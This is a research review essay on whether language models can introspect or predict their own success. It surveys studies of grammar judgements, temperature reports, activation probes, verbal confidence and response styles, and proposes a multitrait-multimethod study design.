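Whether a model succeeds at a task depends partly on how hard the task is, so a model predicting its own success has little to report that is specific to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* examines something about a model that researchers can measure directly, which is its preference between two sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". It compares the probability the model assigns to each sentence with the model's answers when asked which sentence is better, or whether each is acceptable. The researchers used eight versions of the question, 1,048 sentence pairs and 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

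Asking the models and reading their probabilities both usually picked the grammatical sentence, but the two methods agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was about .25. Raw agreement would have looked much better, because two methods that are each right 90% of the time and err independently give the same answer on 82% of pairs, even though their kappa is 0. Small models did better when the researchers read their probabilities, and models with 70 billion parameters or more did better when asked.

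Even if agreement is weak, a model could still have self-knowledge if its answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched other models' probabilities. To test this, the researchers correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with every other model's, using the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. No correlation exceeded .25, including those between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

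A model's answers might also fit its own probabilities best simply because every other model differs from it. The collection therefore included near-copies, which developers had trained in the same way from different random starting points. A model's answers fitted a near-copy's probabilities about as well as its own. Overall, the more similar two models' probabilities were, the better one model's answers fitted the other's probabilities, and being the same model did not improve the fit beyond what similarity explained. The analysis was precise enough to detect differences of .03 to .05 between groups of models, so a large additional effect of being the same model is unlikely.

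The result was the same when the models chose the next word of a text. That experiment included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, for which no choice is correct, so two methods could not agree there just because both found the right answer. None of the 21 models was trained to predict itself, unlike the models of Binder and colleagues. The researchers also acknowledge that larger closed models might do better.

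### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had a model write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They treated a correct report as a minimal form of introspection.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models were only judging how odd their sentences sounded. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

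In a second experiment, Song and colleagues showed all four models each sentence and a description of its prompt. The report from the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than another model's guess, and neither was better than chance.

This test provides less evidence about forecasts of success than the grammar experiment does. Software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so a model can infer the setting only from the text it has already written, which an outsider can also read. The temperature test does show how a self-report can follow the wording of a prompt while seeming to describe the model.

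### What counts as introspection

The researchers disagree partly because they define "introspection" differently. Comsa and Shanahan require only that a model describe an internal state accurately and that the state help cause the description. Their definition allows the model to produce the description in several ways, including by internally simulating what it is likely to do.

Song and colleagues object that a sleeper whose temperature someone else has taken could wake, read the thermometer and correctly report a fever. The fever would have caused the report, but anyone else could have learned of it the same way. They therefore require privileged access, which means that a model's report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could find out with the same amount of computation or less. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, instead say that a model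 has strict privileged access to a fact if its internal states encode the fact and an outsider who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably recover it.

Neither version settles whether the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suggested counts as introspection. A model that predicts its answer by starting to compute it needs no other knowledge of itself. An outsider without access to the model can't do the same, so self-simulation passes Aoki and colleagues' test. Whether it passes Song and colleagues' test is less clear, because an outsider who can run the model could get the real answer with about the same computation. Song and colleagues still cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access.

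Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that simulation gives privileged access but argue that introspection in a strong sense requires more. The model must form a representation of its own state, such as "I reached this answer by guessing", and base its report on that. They contrast this with a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passes a threshold. The program may be perfectly reliable, but it has no representation of its own condition. Accuracy alone can't distinguish such a mechanism from real self-monitoring, so Singh and colleagues also want evidence from inside the network.

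Singh and colleagues built on an earlier experiment in which a researcher altered a model's activations to introduce a concept and asked whether the model noticed anything. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could detect altered activations, often reported an alteration in these trials too. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than that their activations had been altered.

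*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction, because a simulated answer is as useful as an introspected one if it is accurate and takes less compute than attempting the task. Privileged access matters when the user needs information that no other source can provide, for example about a new model with no record of past results.

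### Coarse answers and finer signals

The results from Moran and Whiting depend on yes-or-no forecasts, which leave out how confident a model is. A model that would give a probability of 95% and one that would give 55% both answer yes, so the question adds nothing to the measured difference between them. Moran and Whiting chose this format because models from different companies use graded scales differently, and they acknowledge that a single answer may hide a marginal preference. They collected repeated forecasts from only a few models and did not use them to recalculate pairwise calibration. A stronger test would collect repeated or numerical forecasts from all 20 models.

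Coarseness can't be the whole explanation, since Blandfort and Pawar used numerical predictions and still found no detectable benefit from asking about the model itself. But models do contain a finer signal, at least for facts. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would be right, using activations recorded before any answer. Some classifiers used the model's own activations, and others used those of a different model given the same question. The main experiment used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five question sets.

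Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting whether its answers were correct. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so another model's activations were nearly as informative. On the factual questions where two models got different results, the model's own activations did better, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect score. They did no better on the mathematics problems where the results differed.

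Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success with facts depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. The advantage for facts grew in the later layers of the network, which fits that explanation. But looking only at questions where the two models disagree may exaggerate the advantage. If an outside classifier has picked up signs of the outside model's success, its predictions will be wrong on exactly these questions. That would still be evidence of self-specific information, though in the outside model. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model uses any of this information when asked for a forecast.

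### What shared difficulty is good for

A prediction based on shared difficulty can still help a user decide which answers to check. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tried to make use of this in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They first trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether each of them would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. The two figures are weak evidence for or against self-knowledge.

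In their second, more informative experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the questions, answers and results of eight models together. Its AUROC for judging whether an answer was correct was on average .041 higher than that of predictors each trained on one model's record, with the same amount of training data. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, than a predictor trained on that model's own record (.876 against .853). In a version given only the chosen option, removing the name of the model that had answered lowered AUROC only from .852 to .847. Most of what the predictor had learned was therefore common to many models.

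The general predictor carried over to new models more easily than to new kinds of question. When Xiao and colleagues moved it from exam questions to trivia, it still ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was .105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to .031.

Shared difficulty is much less useful for choosing which model to send a question to. If two models find the same questions hard and differ only in how readily they say yes, sending each question to the more confident one mostly favors the overconfident model. It is better to choose based on each model's past results on similar questions. Qwen3 32B's AUROC for judging Gemma 3 27B's new answers rose from .725 to .796 when Xiao and colleagues showed it five similar questions with Gemma's answers and results. The smaller Qwen3 8B did not improve with the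 same examples.

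## Explaining why self-predictions disagree

Shared difficulty helps to explain why self-predictions agree, but explaining why they disagree requires an account of where a model's answers about itself come from. The practical response depends on which account is right. If a model has a good internal estimate but reports it badly, a better question or extra training could improve the report. If it has several separate abilities, testing one gives little information about the others. If it has only a sense of difficulty and habits of answering, users should rely on past results instead of its self-predictions.

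### Three explanations

A model may have a single internal signal of how likely it is to succeed, which each format distorts differently. Stating a number would round it up to 95, token confidence would mix it with the effects of the prompt, and a bet would reduce it to yes or no. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this view. In four models, stated and token confidence on multiple-choice questions correlated at only about .3 to .4. In one of these models, Gemma 3 27B, the activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in token confidence, and adding one score to the activations barely improved the prediction of the other. Two weakly correlated formats may therefore be partial readings of the same internal state. But that state consists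 of thousands of numbers, which could hold two separate signals, and the researchers themselves propose two components.

A model may instead have several separate abilities, such as assessing a question, checking a finished answer and predicting its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's training experiments support this view, because models that learned to predict their individual answers hardly improved at predicting their tendencies. If both kinds of prediction relied on the same signal, training should have improved both, unless it improved only how the models reported that signal.

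The third explanation is that models combine general knowledge of what is difficult with a habitual response style, such as saying "95" or keeping every answer. This explanation assumes the least about the model, and it fits the cross-model comparisons, which found little in the predictions that was specific to the model making them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also warns that a model can score well on tests of metacognition by using rules of thumb, without any access to its internal states.

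| | One distorted signal | Separate abilities | Difficulty and response style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations | High between all self-predictions, after correction for noise | High only within one kind of self-prediction | Low once the effect of difficulty is gone, except within one format |
| Training | A better signal helps every format | Gains stay with the trained ability | Gains follow the format, because training changes habits |
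| Activations | One pattern predicts every self-prediction, and altering it changes them all | Each ability has its own pattern | Another model's activations predict success about as well |

### Predicting success before the answer

If a model has a general signal of coming success, a probe should be able to find it before the model writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models at the last token of each question. They then took the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. This difference, called a direction, is a set of weights that combines thousands of activations into one score.

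The researchers trained the probe only on trivia and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated forecast and with a classifier that was also trained on trivia but used only the text of the question. The table gives the AUROC of each, averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Stated forecast | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | .78 | .57 | .81 |
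| Birth years of notable people | .75 | .58 | .66 |
| Countries of cities | .84 | .63 | .68 |
| Olympic gold medals | .66 | .55 | .61 |
| Simple sums | .83 | .61 | .44 |
| Maths word problems | .56 | .54 | .57 |

On facts and simple sums, the activations contained much more information about success than the models' stated forecasts did, as we would expect if models have a good signal but report it badly. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was an exception on sums, where its stated forecasts had an AUROC of .91, higher than the probe's.

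The text classifier did better than the probe on trivia in five of the six models, so the wording of familiar questions reveals most of what the probe can detect. On new subjects the probe usually did better, which suggests that it detected more than wording. That could still be something common to many models. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's were some of the highest-scoring, and most models probably know those. The researchers didn't test another model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues did, and found only a small self-specific advantage for facts.

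The failure on word problems is evidence against a single general signal, at least one that a simple set of weights can detect before the model starts working. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on mathematics predicted one small model's success on three sets of maths problems with an average AUROC of .84. The information therefore exists, but different patterns seem to carry it in different subjects.

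Lugoloobi and colleagues also used competition problems with known difficulty for secondary-school students. Probes predicted human difficulty from the models' activations with a rank correlation of .83 to .87, but predicted the model's own success rate from the same activations with a correlation of .40 to .64. This fits the third explanation, since the models represented general difficulty more clearly than their own chance of success. Noise accounts for some of the gap, because they estimated the success rate of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, from only five attempts per problem. But the correlation was still only .64 for two smaller models that made 50 attempts per problem.

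When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the correlation between the probe's estimate of the model's success and its actual success rate fell from .58 to .40. The outcome of a long solution depends partly on what happens along the way, so the activations at the start can't fully predict it. But at every level of reasoning, the probe's estimate predicted the model's failures better than the difficulty of the problems for students did. So the activations contain information about the model that the students' results don't, though it may only reflect what is hard for language models in general.

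Not every experiment finds a useful signal before the answer. A probe that Kumaran trained on Gemma 4 31B's activations at the end of the question predicted whether the model would answer correctly barely better than chance (AUROC .53). The questions were multiple choice, so success also depended on how tempting the wrong options were.

### How a model produces its stated confidence

A model could work out its confidence when asked, or evaluate an answer automatically and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a question, its answer and a request for a rating, and altered its activations one token at a time.

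Altering the activations at the line break just after the answer changed the rating, but altering them at the next token did not. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, and the rating fell even though the question and answer stayed the same. In a third test, they blocked the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, whereas blocking the same token from drawing directly on the line break changed up to 21%. The model had apparently evaluated the answer before it reached the request for a rating.

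Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. So if there is one underlying signal, it can't simply be the probability of the answer's words.

Altering the activations just before the answer had no effect on the rating. This suggests that forecasts and correctness judgements have separate sources, since a forecast can only draw on what the model has computed before it answers. By contrast, when Kumaran, Daw and colleagues changed Gemma's activations at that earlier point, its withdrawal rate ranged from 7% to 67%. However, withdrawal was a fifth option in a multiple-choice question, and they built the intervention by contrasting cases where the model strongly or weakly preferred a real option to withdrawing. The intervention may therefore have affected the choice to withdraw directly. A rating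 and a withdrawal may disagree because the model computes them at different points, but the two experiments differ too much to prove this.

### Being right and sounding confident

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B answers a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it states when asked for a forecast. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation and the second explained 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below .04 throughout the network. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents how likely it is to be right separately from how confident it says it is.

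Two signals can be related even when their probe directions are perpendicular. For example, if two activations correlate at .9 and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second, the cosine similarity of the probes' weights is 0, but their scores still correlate at .9. Miao and Ungar also trained their probes on different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a rating. When they instead compared average activations for high and low values, all under the rating prompt, the similarity reached .26.

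Under a prompt that asked for both an answer and a rating, the similarity fell as low as −.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning disrupting the model's expression of confidence. But they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so asking for both may alone have caused the reversal. Either way, a confidence rating may not mean the same thing when the model gives it along with the answer.

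Kumaran's work on Gemma 4 31B provides stronger evidence of separation. Just after the answer, one probe predicted whether the model would later withdraw it (AUROC .94) much better than another predicted whether it was correct (.66). The similarity between the two probe directions was −.01. Kumaran then isolated the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token confidence. Altering the activations along this component changed how often the model withdrew answers, so the separation affects behaviour. The component varies from question to question but is barely related to correctness, so it looks more like a response tendency than a second kind of self-knowledge.

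A model's tendency to sound confident may also carry over between subjects more than its knowledge of what it can answer. Miao and Ungar built a direction for stated confidence from maths problems and used it to alter answers in other subjects. With Llama 3.1 8B, average stated confidence on trivia ranged from 6% to 77%, depending on how strongly they applied the direction. With Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged only from 53% to 64%. By contrast, the probes for success that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia were of little use on word problems.

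### Why a model may not use a readable signal

A probe is separate from the model, so its success shows only that the activations contain the information, which the parts of the network that produce the answer may not use. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes picked the correct option more often than the models did. Other probes, trained on the same models, predicted which option the model would choose, often with more than 90% accuracy. The activations contained evidence for the right answer even when the model was about to give a different one.

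Researchers usually test whether a model uses a signal by altering the signal and checking whether the output changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read confidence and correctness from tokens where their interventions had no effect, including the one just after the line break. A study that used only probes could have mistaken those tokens for part of the mechanism.

Training can sometimes bring a model's stated confidence closer to what a probe can read from the model. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the best probe on Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of .84, while stated confidence had an AUROC of .55. The exploratory version of the training raised the AUROC of stated confidence to .77, compared with .50 for a control trained on shuffled targets. On a broad exam outside the training data, it rose only from .54 to .62. This is some evidence that poor reporting causes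 part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the model learned to report the signal the probe found. The training targets were based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, so the model could have learned from the answer key which questions are hard. After training, the model also gave almost only two ratings, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%.

### Response styles

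Before interpreting a questionnaire, clinical psychologists check whether the person answered in a fixed pattern. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) applied a similar check to 20 models' decisions to keep, withdraw or bet on their answers. If a model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, or withdraws at least half its right ones, its decisions reveal little about whether any single answer is right. Cacioli classified four of the models as invalid using these and two related criteria. Even in the other 16, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged only .18.

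Models from the same developer sometimes had the same response style. All four Gemini models kept between 91% and 97% of their wrong answers. Reasoning models differed from closely related models, but not in a consistent direction. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, compared with 9% for DeepSeek V3.2. The reasoning version of Qwen 80B kept 97% of its wrong answers, compared with 78% for the standard version. These patterns suggest that training shapes response style, though the study can't isolate the cause.

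Some of the study's results are weaker than they look. Cacioli reports that two underlying dimensions account for 94.6% of the variation in six measures of response style, but much of that follows from the definitions, since one measure is the sum of two others minus 1. Missing data may have distorted another result, in which DeepSeek R1 seemed to contradict itself by withdrawing answers and betting on them. The published table of its decisions covers only 248 of the 524 questions. Cacioli has also not yet tested the thresholds on a new set of models.

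*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) later changed some of the labels. It classifies Gemma 3 1B as valid but leaves the reasoning version of Qwen 80B unclassified, because that model made too few errors (27). It also shows that a model's style depends on the format. Three Gemma models passed the check on keeping and betting, but their stated confidence on a broad exam had an AUROC between .50 and .57. In Cacioli's study, 12 of the 20 models had inconsistent profiles between the tasks where they chose after answering and the task where they chose before. The third explanation is therefore less simple than it first appears, because it requires a separate habit for each format.

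### The human comparison

Doctors face a similar problem when assessing patients who are unaware of their own deficits, a condition called anosognosia. Doctors can interview the patient, compare the patient's questionnaire with a relative's, or compare the patient's predicted test score with the actual one. These measures often agree poorly, partly because they ask about different things and partly because relatives make mistakes too.

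Healthy people's confidence is partly general and partly specific to the task. Some people are more confident than others on almost any task, but how well someone spots their own errors in one task, such as remembering words, predicts only to a limited extent how well they spot them in another. Liu and colleagues note that it is unclear whether language models' metacognitive skills are general or task-specific.

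The human case shows that measures of self-knowledge can disagree even when some self-knowledge exists, so researchers have reason to borrow psychologists' study designs. It doesn't show that a model with conflicting self-predictions has something like a patient's deficit, because brain damage can separate abilities that used to work together, while a model's training may never have connected the corresponding abilities. Human studies also compare many separate people, whereas models from one developer often share training data and methods, so 20 such models provide less independent evidence than 20 people.

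### A design that would separate the explanations

None of the studies described so far varies the kind of self-prediction, the question format and the subject together. A suitable design is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. It measures several traits with several methods and correlates every score with every other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used this design to compare two personality questionnaires. For self-predictions, the traits would be the kinds of prediction and the methods would be the question formats.

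1. Choose 300 factual questions and 300 maths problems, with the model getting about half of each right.
2. For each question, get a forecast of success, a correctness judgement of a stored answer, and a prediction of whether the model would keep that answer if a user objected.
3. Get each of these as a stated number, as the token probability of "yes", and through choices between pairs of questions. In the last format, a question's score is the share of its pairs in which the model chose it.
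4. Measure how often the model succeeds and how often it gives in to the user.
5. Measure the same outcomes in several other models to estimate the difficulty of each question.
6. Repeat some of the self-predictions with reworded prompts to estimate their reliability.

Each question then has nine scores, which form 36 pairs. Nine pairs involve the same kind of self-prediction in different formats, nine involve different kinds in the same format, and the other 18 share neither. Suppose that shared difficulty causes 40% of the variation in every score, noise causes 30%, and the remaining 30% comes from a source that depends on the explanation. If there is one signal, all nine scores share this source. If there are separate abilities, scores of the same kind share it, and if there is a response style, scores in the same format share it. The table shows the correlations we would expect before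 and after removing the effect of difficulty.

| Pairs of scores | One signal | Separate abilities | Difficulty and response style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind, different formats | .70 → .50 | .70 → .50 | .40 → 0 |
| Different kinds, same format | .70 → .50 | .40 → 0 | .70 → .50 |
| Different kinds and formats | .70 → .50 | .40 → 0 | .40 → 0 |

Before the adjustment, every correlation is at least .40, so a researcher who looked at only a few pairs could find support for any of the explanations. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) summarises Campbell and Fiske's criteria, one of which is that the same trait measured by different methods should correlate more strongly than different traits measured by the same method. Of the explanations, only separate abilities would meet this criterion here. Real results will probably be a mixture. But with 300 questions,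 the standard error of a correlation near zero is about .06, so the test could easily distinguish .50 from 0.

In a study of self-predictions, it is safer to estimate each question's difficulty from the other models' results than from the average of its nine scores. Subtracting that average would remove any single internal signal along with difficulty. Subtracting averages can also lower correlations. *EviDial* (2026) assessed nine depression symptoms under five protocols. Scores for the same symptom under different protocols correlated at .74, and scores for different symptoms under the same protocol at .31. Subtracting each participant's average reduced these correlations to .62 and −.07. For nine unrelated symptoms, the subtraction alone would produce correlations of about −.13.

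Some response styles don't show up in this matrix. If a model adds 20 points to every stated number, the average rises but the correlations between questions don't change. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare many models and check whether those with high stated forecasts also have high stated judgements, in both subjects.

Factual questions and maths problems are different items, so their scores can't be correlated question by question. The researcher can instead train a probe on one subject and test it on the other, then alter the activations it uses and see which self-predictions change. If there is a single general signal, the probe should work in both subjects and altering the activations should change all nine scores. The researcher can then check whether the scores still predict the model's own results after the adjustment for difficulty, because a general readiness to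 commit could affect all nine scores without tracking success.
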